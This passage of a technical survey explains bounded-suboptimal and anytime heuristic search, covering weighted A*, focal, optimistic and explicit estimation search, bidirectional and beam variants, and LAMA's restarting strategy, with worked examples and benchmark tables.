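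Hami and Sturtevant (2025), in *Suboptimal Search with Dynamic Distribution of Suboptimality*, found, however, that in a driving domain with speed and momentum, PWXD did poorly and one of the rankings that spend the allowance early did very well. Since no fixed distribution suits every domain, their algorithm, DSWA\*, chooses the distribution during the search. It divides states into regions by the ratio of g to h, which tends to rise as a search moves from start to goal. The first time the search generates a state in a new region, a policy picks a weight between 1 and 2w − 1 for that region. The algorithm restricts the choice so that the finished ranking meets the conditions above, and it never has to re-expand a state or re-sort the open list.

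One policy tracks how expansions were spread over the last three regions and picks a larger weight when the search isn't moving forward. Another compares the cost of each step with the heuristic's estimate for it and picks the largest weight when the step costs more than expected. The second policy needed roughly a tenth of the expansions of the best older method on sliding tiles and random grids with patches of unexpectedly costly terrain. These tests suited it because steps in the patches cost 2w − 1 times the normal amount, which matches the largest weight the policy can choose. The advantage disappeared in mazes with a weak heuristic. There a search can reach a state that has a very low h but is far from the goal, and by then it has fixed the weights for nearly every region. A stronger heuristic restored the advantage.

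### How much of the allowance a search uses

Users of weighted A\* had long suspected that its plans were much better than the bound w guarantees, but had published little data. Holte and colleagues ran it on 568 planning competition tasks from 42 domains, with six heuristics and six values of w from 1.2 to 16. They added 400 tasks from the 15-puzzle, a pancake puzzle and vehicle routing. The relevant ratio is C/C\*, the cost of the returned plan divided by the lowest possible cost.

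On the competition tasks, the median ratio was 1.0 for five of the six heuristics at every value of w, including 16, so at least half of those plans were optimal. For the sixth heuristic, the median rose to only 1.1. Three quarters of the ratios were below 1.15, or below 1.3 for the sixth heuristic. Few ratios exceeded the square root of w: 73 of the 568 at w = 1.2, 25 at w = 2 and none at w = 16. In the three other domains, the median was above 1.0 from w = 2 upwards, but the worst ratios were lower than on the competition tasks.

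The competition tasks were limited to those that other planners had already solved optimally, so that C\* was known, and that weighted A\* solved within 30 minutes with every heuristic and every w. The figures may therefore be different for larger tasks.

In the four-state run with w = 2, the plan costs 8 and the limit is 12, and the steps of the proof account for the difference of 4. When the search takes G, the open state on the cheapest path is A, with f = 3 + 2 × 3 = 9. Step 1 contributes 1 to the difference, because G has f = 8 rather than 9. Step 2 contributes nothing, because h(A) is exact. Step 3 contributes the other 3 by doubling the cost of reaching A, which is 3. This doubling is not required and only makes the algebra simpler.

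Holte and colleagues remove the doubling and also correct a further source of error. The chain of inequalities holds every time the search takes a state, but the usual proof applies it only to the last one. Let F be the highest f of any state the search took off the open list, and let g<sub>min</sub> be the lowest g on the list at that moment. Without step 3, the chain gives

F ≤ w·C\* − (w − 1)·g<sub>min</sub>, and so C\* ≥ (F + (w − 1)·g<sub>min</sub>)/w.

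In the run with w = 2, the start state had f = 10 and g<sub>min</sub> was 0, so C\* is at least 5 and the plan, which costs 8, costs at most 1.6 times C\*. If the heuristic is consistent, the lowest unweighted g + h on the open list at the end provably gives a bound at least as good. Here the lowest value is A's 6, so the plan costs at most 8/6 times C\*, which is the true ratio.

These corrections can fail if the search has skipped re-expansions. In the first example with P and Q, such a search ends with only the goal on the open list, at g + h = 10. The calculation would then make the plan of cost 10 appear optimal, although C\* is 9.

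With all but one heuristic, the correction based on F gave the exact ratio for at least a quarter of the competition tasks when w was 2 or more. It did noticeably worse with the other heuristic. On the puzzles and routing tasks it was rarely exact, and its typical error became small only at higher weights. Still, a user who sets w = 8 can often learn afterwards, with almost no extra computation, that the plan is much closer to optimal than a factor of 8.

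### When a larger weight slows the search

A larger w permits more plans, but it does not always make the search faster. Wilt and Ruml (2012), in *When does Weighted A\* Fail?*, tested A\*, weights from 1.1 to 20, and greedy search on eleven variants of benchmark problems. In most of them, the number of expansions fell as w rose, but in four it fell at first and then rose again. In two of those four, greedy search, which accepts any plan, expanded more states than A\*, which finds an optimal one.

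They then looked for a property of the heuristic that would predict this, and found that the size of its error did not. In a version of the Towers of Hanoi, the heuristic was off by 29 per cent on average and greedy search worked well. In a version of TopSpin, a puzzle about sorting numbered discs on a ring with a turnstile, it was off by 20 per cent and greedy search failed. The average size of the traps in which h is misleadingly low did not predict it either. On the 11-puzzle, these traps contained 2.48 states on average when every move costs 1 and 2.47 when moving tile n costs 1/n, yet greedy search is fast in the first case and slow in the second.

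What did predict it was the correlation between h and the number of steps to the goal, as opposed to their cost. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that both measures put the states in the same order:

| Problem | h and remaining cost | h and remaining steps | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11-puzzle, equal costs | 0.71 | 0.71 | fast |
| TopSpin, turnstile of 3 | 0.52 | 0.52 | fast |
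| TopSpin, turnstile of 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | slow |
| 11-puzzle, cost 1/n | 0.66 | 0.34 | slow |
| City navigation, 4 links | 0.75 | 0.16 | slow |
| City navigation, 5 links | 0.95 | 0.07 | fast |

In city navigation, 150 cities each contain 150 places, and every road out of a city starts at a single hub. Distances inside a city are tiny compared with those between cities, so straight-line distance to the goal poorly predicts how many steps remain. The last row is an exception to the rule because the number of steps no longer matters when h tracks the remaining cost almost perfectly.

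A\* benefits from high values of h because they let it rule out states sooner. Greedy search uses only the order in which h ranks states, so halving every value would change nothing. In a later paper, *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search* (2016), Wilt and Ruml show that established advice on building heuristics for optimal search can fail for suboptimal search for this kind of reason. Cushing and colleagues object more generally that weighted A\*, like A\*, returns no plan until the proof is finished, so a user who just wants a plan may wait a long time for a guarantee they don't need.

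### Searching from both ends

A planner can also search forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time, until the two searches meet. In *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics*, Shperberg, Morad and colleagues (2025) compared several weighted versions of this search with ordinary weighted A\*. The simplest, WBiA\*, uses g + w·h in both directions.

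Their own version, WBAE\*, adds a correction. When the forward search reaches a state by a path of cost g from the start, the backward search has a heuristic estimate of the same distance. The amount by which that estimate falls short of g is d. WBAE\* ranks states by g + w·h + λ·d, where λ can be any number up to w. It stops when it has a plan that costs no more than the average of the lowest ranks in the two directions. If the heuristic is consistent, that average never exceeds w·C\*.

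The correction raises the lower bound faster, which helps with the proof. But d tends to be large for states far from where the search began, and a search has to expand those to find a plan. Shperberg and colleagues therefore expected a large λ to work better when the heuristic is weak and w is small, and a small λ to work better when the heuristic is more accurate or w is large. Average expansions on the 15-puzzle fit this:

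| w | Weighted A\* | WBiA\* (no correction) | WBAE\* with λ = 1/w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | 19 million | 3 million |
| 1.1 | 10 million | 4 million | 1 million |
| 1.2 | 3 million | 658,000 | 449,000 |
| 1.5 | 320,000 | 78,000 | 143,000 |
| 2 | 41,000 | 29,000 | 34,000 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 11,000 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

WBAE\* has the clearest lead up to about w = 1.2, where most of the search effort goes into proving the bound. From w = 1.5 the correction hinders the search, and from w = 3 the algorithms perform almost equally well. However, when the cost of moving a tile equals the number on it, WBAE\* still needs only a fifth as many expansions, even at w = 10.

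The heuristic matters at least as much as w. On the Towers of Hanoi with four pegs, some two-way search beat weighted A\* at every weight. With the weakest heuristic tested there, weighted A\* needed 331,000 expansions at w = 10, while WBiA\* needed 43,000. On a pancake puzzle with a very accurate heuristic, weighted A\* was best at nearly every weight, and on maps from a video game no two-way search had a lower average. All of these problems have a single goal state, but a planning task's goal can leave many variables unspecified, so a backward search may have to start from a large set of states.

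A newer alternative builds on beam search, which gives up the strict best-first order. Beam search moves forward one layer of depth at a time and keeps only a fixed number of promising states in each layer, which is fast but gives no guarantee. In *Bounded-Suboptimal Beam Search*, Thomas, Wissow and colleagues add a guarantee by tracking the lowest g + h among all open states and returning a plan only when its cost is at most w times that value. One version uses every second expansion to raise this lower bound. On the 15-puzzle with three different cost rules, it was significantly faster than weighted A\* at every tested w from 1.09 upwards. Weighted A\* was still the best very close to w = 1, where it is practically A\*. They have so far tested only this puzzle, which has none of the dead ends known to cause difficulty for beam search.

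## Focal search: separating the guide from the guarantee

Weighted A\* uses one heuristic both to choose where to search and to guarantee the cost of the plan. This restricts the choice of heuristic, because the guarantee can fail if it ever overestimates. In 1982 Judea Pearl and Jin Kim published focal search, which uses a separate estimate for each purpose.

Focal search keeps two lists. The open list is ordered by f = g + h with an admissible h, as in A\*, and f<sub>min</sub> is the lowest f on it. The focal list contains only the open states whose f is at most w·f<sub>min</sub>. The search always expands a state from the focal list, and it may use any rule to choose which one. Pearl and Kim chose the state that seemed closest to the goal.

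In A\*, f<sub>min</sub> is a lower bound on C\*. Thayer and Ruml (2008) note in *Faster Than Weighted A\** that this holds for any search that keeps an open list, regardless of the order in which it expands states. When focal search takes a goal state from the focal list, h is 0, so f equals the cost of the plan. That cost is therefore at most w·f<sub>min</sub>, which is at most w·C\*. This guarantee holds for any rule for choosing states from the focal list.

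Thomas and colleagues point out that focal search can't skip re-expansions the way weighted A\* can. A cheaper path that focal search ignores might be the one that keeps f<sub>min</sub> from rising above C\*.

On the four-state graph, with w = 2 and a rule that picks the lowest h, focal search runs as follows:

| State taken | Open list afterwards | f<sub>min</sub> | Limit for the focal list |
|---|---|---|---|
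| S | B (f = 5), A (f = 6) | 5 | 10 |
| B | A (f = 6), G (f = 8) | 6 | 12 |
| G | the search returns S–B–G, cost 8 | | |

The user asked for a plan within a factor of 2 of optimal, but because f<sub>min</sub> is 6 when the search ends, the plan of cost 8 is guaranteed to be within a factor of 8/6, or about 1.33. On this graph, focal search accepts that plan for every w the guarantee allows, which is any w of at least 4/3, whereas weighted A\* accepts it only once w reaches 5/3.

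The rule for choosing a node from the focal list can use any estimate, even one learned from earlier searches or one that is often too high. It can also estimate the number of steps to the goal instead of their cost, which helps in the problems where Wilt and Ruml found greedy search on h to be slow. A bad estimate may waste a lot of time, but any plan the search returns will still cost at most w·C\*.

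Pearl and Kim's rule often wastes time, as Thayer and Ruml (2010) explain in *Finding Acceptable Solutions Faster Using Inadmissible Information*. Because f usually rises along a path, the states that seem closest to the goal tend to have the highest f on the focal list. Their children then exceed the limit, so the focal list keeps emptying and refilling as the search goes back to states nearer the start.

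### Optimistic search

Thayer and Ruml's 2008 paper took a different approach, based on the observation that weighted A\* usually returns much better plans than w requires. Their optimistic search has two phases:

1. Run weighted A\* with a weight higher than the user's w. They used 2w − 1, a choice they describe as arbitrary.
2. Once there is a plan, expand the open state with the lowest f, again and again, until w·f<sub>min</sub> is at least the cost of the plan.

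The second phase, called clean-up, only has to raise the lower bound. If the first plan is too costly, the search continues until it finds a better one. To guard against this, it returns to the greedier order whenever an open state appears, by that order, to lead to a cheaper plan.

On the four-state graph with w = 1.5, the first phase uses a weight of 2 and finds the plan of cost 8 after two expansions. The limit is 1.5 × 6 = 9, so the plan is already within it and no clean-up is needed. With w = 1.3 and the same first-phase weight, the limit would be 7.8, so the search would have to expand A and would find the plan of cost 6.

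Thayer and Ruml tested optimistic search on grids, the 15-puzzle, the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) and temporal planning, where actions take time and the planner minimizes total duration. Optimistic search behaved much like weighted A\* with a higher weight, but kept the tighter guarantee. In planning, it often halved the search effort when w was small. It also shared the weaknesses of weighted A\*. In one planning domain where weighted A\* slows down at high weights, optimistic search began to slow down at a lower weight. On grids where the cost of a move depends on the row, a version of weighted A\* that skips re-expansions beat it at all but the largest weights.

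Clean-up is slow when many states have an f below the plan's cost divided by w. *Revisiting Suboptimal Search* (Chen, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) shows that the search can sometimes avoid it by taking a lower bound from the first phase, much as Holte and colleagues do in their correction. If weighted A\* ranks states by h + g/w and h is consistent, the highest rank among the states it has expanded can't exceed C\*. In one example, a first phase with a weight of 2 returned a plan of cost 100.16. The highest rank was 68.30, so the plan cost at most 1.47 times C\*. A user who had asked for 1.5 could have the plan at once, whereas the older test would have required the search to raise f<sub>min</sub> to 66.77 first.

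### Explicit estimation search

Optimistic search relies on past experience that weighted A\* beats its bound, which may not hold in a new domain. Explicit estimation search, from Thayer and Ruml's 2010 report, instead estimates what each state is likely to lead to. It uses three quantities:

- h, the usual admissible estimate of the remaining cost, which supplies f and the lower bound f<sub>min</sub>;
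- ĥ, a best guess at the remaining cost, which may be too high, and which gives a predicted plan cost f̂ = g + ĥ;
- d̂, a best guess at the number of steps left.

A user can supply the two guesses, or the search can learn them as it runs. If h were perfect, a state and its best child would have the same f, so any rise in f between them measures the error in h over one step. The search averages these errors and adds the average to h once for each step that seems to remain. On the four-state graph, f does not rise from S to B, but it rises by 3 from B to G, for an average of 1.5. The guess for A would then be 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The true cost is 3, so this guess is inadmissible. It would put the guarantee at risk in weighted A\*, but in focal search it affects only the order of the search.

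To pick the next state, explicit estimation search works down a short list:

1. Consider the states whose f̂ is within a factor w of the lowest f̂, and take the one with the fewest estimated steps left. Expand it if its f̂ is at most w·f<sub>min</sub>.
2. Otherwise, take the state with the lowest f̂, and expand it if it passes the same test.
3. Otherwise, expand the state with the lowest f, which may raise f<sub>min</sub>.

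As long as ĥ is never below h, every state that passes the test also has an f of at most w·f<sub>min</sub>, so the proof for focal search applies. The search establishes the bound as it runs, so any plan it returns is within the limit.

Thayer and Ruml compared running times across eight domains, including robot navigation, grids, sliding tiles, and a robot vacuum cleaner that has to collect piles of dirt. The table gives the average time relative to explicit estimation search, so a figure above 1 means slower:

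| Algorithm | w = 1.5 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted A\* | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Optimistic search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Pearl and Kim's focal search | 50.4 | 28.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Explicit estimation search was the fastest in only two of the eight domains, but it was never worse than third, while each of the other algorithms did very badly in at least one domain. The averages mostly reflect those failures. Explicit estimation search also has to maintain three ordered lists, and when expanding a state takes very little computation, as on grids, this overhead can cancel out the benefit of a better expansion order.

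Explicit estimation search did less well on planning tasks. *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search* (Fickert, Gu and Ruml, 2022) compared algorithms on 1,652 tasks from the optimal tracks of the planning competitions, with 30 minutes per task and LM-cut as the heuristic. At w = 1.5, explicit estimation search solved 967 tasks and weighted A\* solved 995. A much cruder method solved 1,025. It keeps lists similar to those in explicit estimation search, ordered by steps left, by f̂ and by f, and takes a state from each in turn.

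Another of their results helps explain this. They tried a focal search guided by expected effort, the estimated number of steps left divided by the estimated chance that the resulting plan will be within the limit. It solved only 894 tasks, and f<sub>min</sub> rose much more slowly than in explicit estimation search. When they applied this rule to only every third expansion, and used the other two to expand the nodes with the lowest f̂ and the lowest f, the search solved 1,052 tasks, the most in the study. The first version had done too little to raise the lower bound.

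### When the lower bound stalls

The value of f<sub>min</sub> can't rise until the search has expanded every open state with the lowest f, along with any descendants that have the same f. A search that follows its guide elsewhere may leave a few of these states unexpanded for a long time. The limit w·f<sub>min</sub> then stays the same, which keeps good states with f just above it off the focal list.

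Vu, Le and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Probabilistic Focal Search*. They point out that no focal search can return a plan while f<sub>min</sub> is below C\*/w, because the limit is then below C\* and every plan costs at least C\*. For example, if C\* is 50 and w is 1.25, f<sub>min</sub> must reach 40 before the search can return a plan, however good the guide is.

Their remedy is to choose randomly between two rules before each expansion. With probability p, the search expands the state that its guide ranks best. Otherwise it expands the state with the lowest f, which is always on the focal list, so the guarantee still holds. With p = 1 the algorithm is ordinary focal search, and with p = 0 it expands states in the order of A\*.

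They tested p = 0.7 on the 15-puzzle with three cost rules, on stacks of 40 to 101 pancakes, and on travelling salesman problems with 40 and 50 cities. The table combines seven values of w from 1.05 to 2, and counts a failed run as the full 300 seconds:

| Problem | Solved, focal search | Solved, with coin toss | Mean time, focal search | Mean time, with coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-puzzle | 44.3% | 83.6% | 169 s | 51 s |
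| Pancakes | 70.2% | 72.0% | 90 s | 85 s |
| 40 cities | 78.6% | 99.4% | 83 s | 4 s |
| 50 cities | 58.3% | 96.4% | 135 s | 15 s |

On one hard 15-puzzle instance with w = 1.25, focal search needed 444,774 expansions and the new version 43,972. Each time f<sub>min</sub> rose, a batch of new states joined the focal list, and the search could use the guide to choose among them.

In the pancake puzzle, which has a very accurate heuristic, the coin toss mostly added work. In one example with 101 pancakes, f<sub>min</sub> was 98 from the start, so with w = 1.25 the limit was 122.5. The returned plan cost 117, so the limit never had to rise. Focal search found this plan in 147 expansions. The probabilistic version, with p = 0.8, made the same 147 expansions and 30 more that did not help. On pancake instances that both methods solved, it needed about a third more expansions. Its small lead in the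 table comes from solving slightly more instances overall.

The coin toss also helps less when the limit is looser. With 50 cities and w = 1.05, it raised the number of instances solved from 25 to 77 out of 100. At w = 2, both methods solved all 100, but the one with the coin toss took nearly twice as long. Vu and colleagues also tried the coin toss in dynamic potential search, which uses a different guide, and the coin toss again helped most when w was small. They found no single value of p that suits every domain.

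Their comparison leaves out explicit estimation search and the method of taking turns, which both already use some expansions to raise f<sub>min</sub>. It therefore shows that the coin toss fixes a weakness of plain focal search, but not that it works better than these other remedies.

Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern in their beam searches on the 15-puzzle. They compared two versions of one algorithm, only one of which used every other expansion to raise f<sub>min</sub>. That version was significantly faster for w up to 1.3 under two of the three cost rules, but significantly slower from w = 1.7 upwards under all three.

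### Computing the lower bound first

Another way to avoid a stalled lower bound is to compute the best possible one, C\* itself, before the guided search begins. This requires finding the optimal cost, which focal search is normally used to avoid, but it can be worthwhile when the search is one small part of a larger problem.

*Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this for the problem of moving many robots through a warehouse or similar space without collisions, while keeping their total travel time low. A standard method, ECBS, works on two levels. The lower level plans a path for one robot at a time. The upper level looks for a collision between two paths and creates two branches, each of which forbids one of the two robots from making the move that caused the collision. The lower level then replans that robot's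 path. Both levels use focal search guided by the number of collisions, and ECBS certifies the total travel time using the sum of the robots' individual lower bounds.

Their version replaces the lower-level focal search with two searches. The first finds the cost of the robot's shortest path under the current restrictions. The second looks for a path with few collisions among all those within a factor w of that cost. Suppose w is 1.1, the shortest path costs 11, and f<sub>min</sub> remains at 10. Ordinary focal search would only consider states with an f of up to 11, but the second search can go up to 12.1, so it could use a collision-free path of cost 12.

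The first search finds a valid path, but the algorithm discards it. A slightly longer path that avoids other robots is more useful, because every collision creates more work for the upper level. On test cases that both methods solved, the new version expanded an average of 212,000 states in its guided lower-level searches and 291 upper-level nodes, compared with 416,000 and 427 for ECBS. Even with the extra search, it was 23.5 per cent faster on average on small and medium maps when both methods used the same further optimizations. It was slower on two large maps, where the robots rarely met. The shortest path there was usually free of collisions already, so the second search brought no benefit.

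Tang and colleagues can do this because finding a shortest path for one robot is easy, and their method never has to find the best set of paths for all the robots together, which is NP-hard.

### The work that a guarantee requires

All of these algorithms need a lower bound on C\*, because they can guarantee that a plan of cost C is within a factor w of the cheapest only after showing that C\* is at least C/w. If the bound comes from the open list, the search must expand every state it reaches whose f is below C/w, whereas A\* must expand those whose f is below C\*. A larger w therefore reduces the number of states the search must expand to prove its guarantee, but it may still have to expand some.

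How much work remains depends on the heuristic. In the Gripper task with 16 balls, if the heuristic is off by 1, f<sub>min</sub> starts at 46. The optimal plan has 47 actions, so it is within 2.2 per cent of the lower bound as soon as the search finds it, and a user who accepts that margin can skip the 5 million expansions that A\* needs for the proof. With no heuristic, f<sub>min</sub> starts at 0, and the search would have to expand every state within 23 actions of the initial state to certify the same plan to within a factor of 2.

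Search algorithms sometimes spend effort on this proof when the user doesn't need it. Wissow, Yu and Ruml (2024), in *Tunable Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, argue that people often choose weighted A\* because w is a convenient way to trade plan quality for speed, and don't care about the guarantee. They examine what they call "the price of bounded suboptimality" and propose Speed\*, an algorithm that lets users adjust this tradeoff but gives no guarantee. It ranks states by g + h plus a multiple of the estimated number of steps left, and the user sets the multiple. It needs only one list, and returns the first plan it generates unless the user chooses the setting for optimal search. In their experiments it often did better than both weighted A\* and the method of taking turns.

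## LAMA: find a plan fast, then improve it

A planner that gives no guarantee can use heuristics that overestimate, and it does not need to compute a lower bound. LAMA, which won the satisficing track of the 2008 planning competition, takes advantage of this. The competition gave each planner 30 minutes per task and scored it only on the cost of its best plan, so a planner gained nothing by stopping early. LAMA therefore finds a plan as quickly as it can, then uses the remaining time to look for lower-cost ones.

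### How LAMA searches

LAMA gets its name from landmarks. A *landmark* is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. In the task of delivering a parcel from the depot to the house, two landmarks are that the parcel is in the van and that the van is at the house. The van being at the bridge is not a landmark, because there is also a direct road.

LAMA looks for landmarks before the search starts, mostly by working backwards from the goal. Only unloading at the house can put the parcel there. That action requires the parcel to be in the van and the van to be at the house, so both facts are landmarks. Deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is PSPACE-hard, as Richter and Westphal note, so LAMA uses only the landmarks that quick tests can find.

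In its basic form, the landmark heuristic counts the landmarks that the plan has not yet reached. In the delivery task, the count is 3 at the start, 2 after loading, 1 when the van arrives and 0 after unloading. A landmark counts again if it has become false and the plan still needs it. For example, if the van leaves the depot without the parcel, it will have to return.

LAMA's other heuristic is a variant of the one in FF, the planner that solved all the Gripper tasks in milliseconds. The heuristic solves an easier version of the task, in which actions never make anything false. In this version, once the van has driven from the depot to the house, it is at both places, so it never has to drive back. The heuristic finds a plan for this easier task, not necessarily the cheapest one, and uses the plan's size as its estimate.

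Both heuristics add the estimated cost to the estimated number of actions. Some competition tasks have actions that cost nothing, and a search that considers only cost could follow long sequences of them without getting nearer to the goal. The sum favours short plans, sometimes over plans with a lower cost. In the delivery task, the direct road counts as 6 + 1 = 7, and the route over the bridge counts as (2 + 1) + (3 + 1) = 7, although the bridge route costs 1 less. In Richter and Westphal's tests, a version that ignored costs did about as well.

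The search keeps a separate open list for each heuristic. It adds every new state to both lists and takes states from them in turn, so that one heuristic can make up for the other's mistakes. The heuristics also mark some actions as *preferred*, such as those that lead directly to the next landmark. Two extra lists hold only the states that preferred actions lead to. Whenever the search finds a state with a better estimate than any before, it takes at least the next 1,000 states from these extra lists. Values from 100 to 50,000 worked about as well.

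LAMA also saves time by postponing heuristic calculations. It stores each new state with its parent's estimate, and computes the state's own estimate only when it takes the state off a list. This makes the order of the search less accurate, but LAMA never has to compute estimates for the many states that stay on the lists.

Corrêa and Seipp (2024), in *Consolidating LAMA with Best-First Width Search*, measured what the individual lists contribute. They began with a single list of their own, which favours states with facts that are new to the search. With a limit of five minutes per task, it solved 1,668 of 2,426 competition tasks. Adding one of LAMA's lists had these effects:

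| Added list | All states | Only states from preferred actions |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark heuristic | 1,803 | 2,001 |
| FF heuristic | 2,023 | 2,081 |

The restricted list was better with both heuristics, and Corrêa and Seipp conclude that the lists for preferred actions matter most. LAMA's first search, which uses its own four lists, also solved 2,081 tasks.

### From the first plan to better ones

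LAMA runs a series of searches:

1. Run greedy best-first search until it finds a plan. The cost of this plan becomes the bound.
2. Empty the open lists and start weighted A\* from the initial state, with a high weight. Discard any state whose g is equal to or above the bound, because no plan through it can be cheaper than the current one.
3. When the search finds a cheaper plan, lower the bound to its cost, lower the weight and go back to step 2.
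4. Stop when time runs out, or when a search has no states left to expand.

Each lower weight makes the search less greedy. On the four-state graph, with the estimates from the earlier table in place of LAMA's own heuristics and weights of 5 and then 3, the loop runs as follows:

| Search | States expanded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | S, B | plan S–B–G, cost 8 |
| Weighted A\*, w = 5, bound 8 | S, B, A | plan S–A–G, cost 6 |
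| Weighted A\*, w = 3, bound 6 | S, B, A | no cheaper plan; no states left |

Without the bound, the second search, weighted A\* with a weight of 5, would go through B and return the plan of cost 8 again. With the bound, it reaches G through B with g = 8, discards that path, and has to try A. The third search reaches G by both routes and discards both paths, which rules out every plan cheaper than 6.

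With an admissible heuristic, the planner could discard more states. In the third search, A has f = 3 + 3 = 6, so no plan through A can cost less than 6 and the planner needn't expand it. LAMA can't use this test because its heuristics may overestimate, so a plan through A could cost less than 6 even when f is 6. It has to compare g alone with the bound. For the same reason, it can't report how far its current plan might be from the cheapest.

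### Slowing LAMA down

Richter and Westphal examined whether LAMA had won mainly because its code was fast. To see how it would have done if its search had been 10 or 100 times slower, they cut it off after 3 minutes or 18 seconds. They compared the results with the organisers' baseline, which was FF with the action costs removed. A planner's competition score for each task is the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of its own plan, or 0 if it finds none. There are 270 tasks from nine domains, so the maximum total is 270 points.

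| Planner | Score | Score without Cyber Security |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 227 | 199 |
| LAMA, 10 times slower | 218 | 191 |
| LAMA, 100 times slower | 183 | 157 |
| FF baseline | 169 | 165 |

The first column supports their conclusion that efficient code was not the main reason for LAMA's success. With a tenth of the time, LAMA lost only 4 per cent of its score, and even with a hundredth it stayed ahead of the baseline. But unlike the tenfold result, the hundredfold result depends on a single domain, Cyber Security, where the baseline had trouble reading the very large task descriptions and scored only 4 points out of 30. Over the other eight domains, LAMA with a hundredth of the time falls slightly behind the baseline.

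The later searches matter too, since LAMA would have scored only 182 points if it had stopped at its first plan.

### Three ways to keep improving

LAMA is an anytime algorithm. Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced the term in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* for planners that must respond to events when the time available varies. Algorithms that come within some factor of the optimum in polynomial time already existed, but Dean and Boddy argued that even polynomial time is too long for many planning tasks.

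The simplest way to turn weighted A\* into an anytime algorithm is to let it continue after its first plan. Eric Hansen and Rong Zhou analyse this method in *Anytime Heuristic Search*. The search keeps the same weight and open list throughout, and uses an admissible h to discard any state whose unweighted f is at least the cost of the best plan so far. On the four-state graph with w = 2, it finds the plan of cost 8 after expanding S and B. A is still open with f = 6, so this plan costs at most 2 more than an optimal one. The search then expands A, finds the plan of cost 6, and stops because no open states remain. It has expanded three states, as many as A\*.

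*ARA\** (Anytime Repairing A\*; Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, 2003) lowers the weight between searches but keeps most of the earlier work. Within one search, it expands each state at most once. If it finds a cheaper path to a state it has already expanded, it puts the state on a waiting list. Before the next search, it moves the waiting states to the open list and re-sorts that list for the new weight. It then only has to expand states whose path costs have changed or that it has not yet expanded.

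With each plan, ARA\* reports a limit on how far the plan can be from optimal. This limit is the smaller of w and the plan's cost divided by the lowest g + h among the open and waiting states. In a small grid example, lowering w from 2.5 to 1.5 took ARA\* one further expansion, while a new weighted A\* search took 15. ARA\* took 23 expansions in total to find a path and prove it optimal, three more than a single A\* search.

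The savings were much larger for a simulated robot arm with six joints, where moving the joints near the base had a higher cost. ARA\* took 11.7 seconds to find a plan that was provably within a factor of 4.5 of optimal. A series of separate weighted A\* searches took 27.4 minutes, about 140 times as long, and the version that continues took 8.8 minutes. In a simpler test, Likhachev and colleagues also let ARA\* run until it had proved its plan optimal. ARA\* took 5.5 minutes and A\* took 5.3, so finding the intermediate plans added little time.

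LAMA discards its open lists instead. Its developers arrived at this seemingly wasteful method through practice. In a 2009 talk, Richter, Thayer and Ruml recalled that, as they prepared for the competition, separate runs of weighted A\* seemed to do better than one continued search.

### Why starting again can help

Richter, Thayer and Ruml (2010), in *The Joy of Forgetting*, attribute the problem with continued search to *low-h bias*, which arises from the states left on the open list. When a search reaches a goal, it has just expanded the states that lead there, so the list contains many of their neighbours, which are close to the goal and have low h. Even with a lower weight, the search tends to expand these neighbours before it returns to states near the start. It therefore improves the end of the plan, even though the mistake that raised the plan's cost may be at the beginning.

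On the largest Gripper task, with 42 balls, both methods first found a plan of 165 actions, in which the robot carries nearly every ball separately, and then one of 163. The continuing and repairing versions next found a plan of 161 actions, which differed from the 163-action plan only from action 145 onwards. They found nothing better in the remaining 29 minutes. The restarting version changed the plan from its first action and found one with 125 actions, the minimum by the 3n − 1 rule, in 0.84 seconds and 16,919 expansions.

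They also compared the methods on 1,096 tasks from the competitions of 1998 to 2006, using the FF heuristic and weights of 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1. All the versions based on weighted A\* solved essentially the same tasks, but restarting found the best plan in 65 per cent of them, compared with at most 51 per cent for any other method. The programs shared most of their code, so the restarts are a likely cause of the difference. Restarting was better than the other weighted A\* versions in 40 per cent of the domains and about equal in the rest.

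Restarting the search took little extra time because the planner kept the heuristic value of every state it had encountered and the best path found to it. Computing heuristic values took about 80 per cent of the running time in these experiments, so expanding a state again took little time compared with evaluating a new one.

Low-h bias depends on the pattern of the heuristic's errors. Richter and colleagues built an artificial search tree in which neighbouring states had similar errors, so a whole region could look better than it was. Restarting had a clear advantage in this tree. When they made the errors completely random, the advantage disappeared unless the heuristic was very accurate. Random errors do not keep drawing the search into the same region, so it explores more of the top of the tree even without restarting.

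*Anytime Heuristic Search: Frameworks and Algorithms*, by Thayer and Ruml, found instead that same year that repairing was the best method overall. They combined continuing, repairing and restarting with several search algorithms and tested them on eight benchmarks, including grids, robot pathfinding and the travelling salesman problem. They observed low-h bias in only one benchmark, a planning problem for a robot vacuum cleaner. On one type of grid, they scored plan quality over 300 seconds, with a maximum score of 300. With weighted A\*, continuing scored 263, restarting 288 and repairing 299.

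The two results are compatible because grids and planning tasks favor different methods. Many paths lead to the same cell of a grid, so a search can waste most of its time on re-expansions. Repairing postpones them. In the planning experiments, the heuristics were slow to compute and made systematic errors. In their survey, Thayer and Ruml advise trying repairing first, and recommend restarting where there is low-h bias and expansions take little time. The planning experiments are more relevant to a planner like LAMA.

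### When to stop

Someone has to decide when to stop an anytime algorithm. In the competition, the organisers set a deadline. ARA\* reports a limit on how far its plan can be from optimal, so a user can also stop once that limit is low enough, such as 10 per cent. LAMA reports no such limit, so its user can base the decision only on the plans found so far and the time elapsed.

A more principled rule is to weigh the expected improvement against the time needed to find it. Suppose the current plan costs 8, each second of search counts as much as 0.5 units of driving, and the next second has an even chance of producing a plan of cost 6. The expected saving is 1, which is more than 0.5, so the search should continue.

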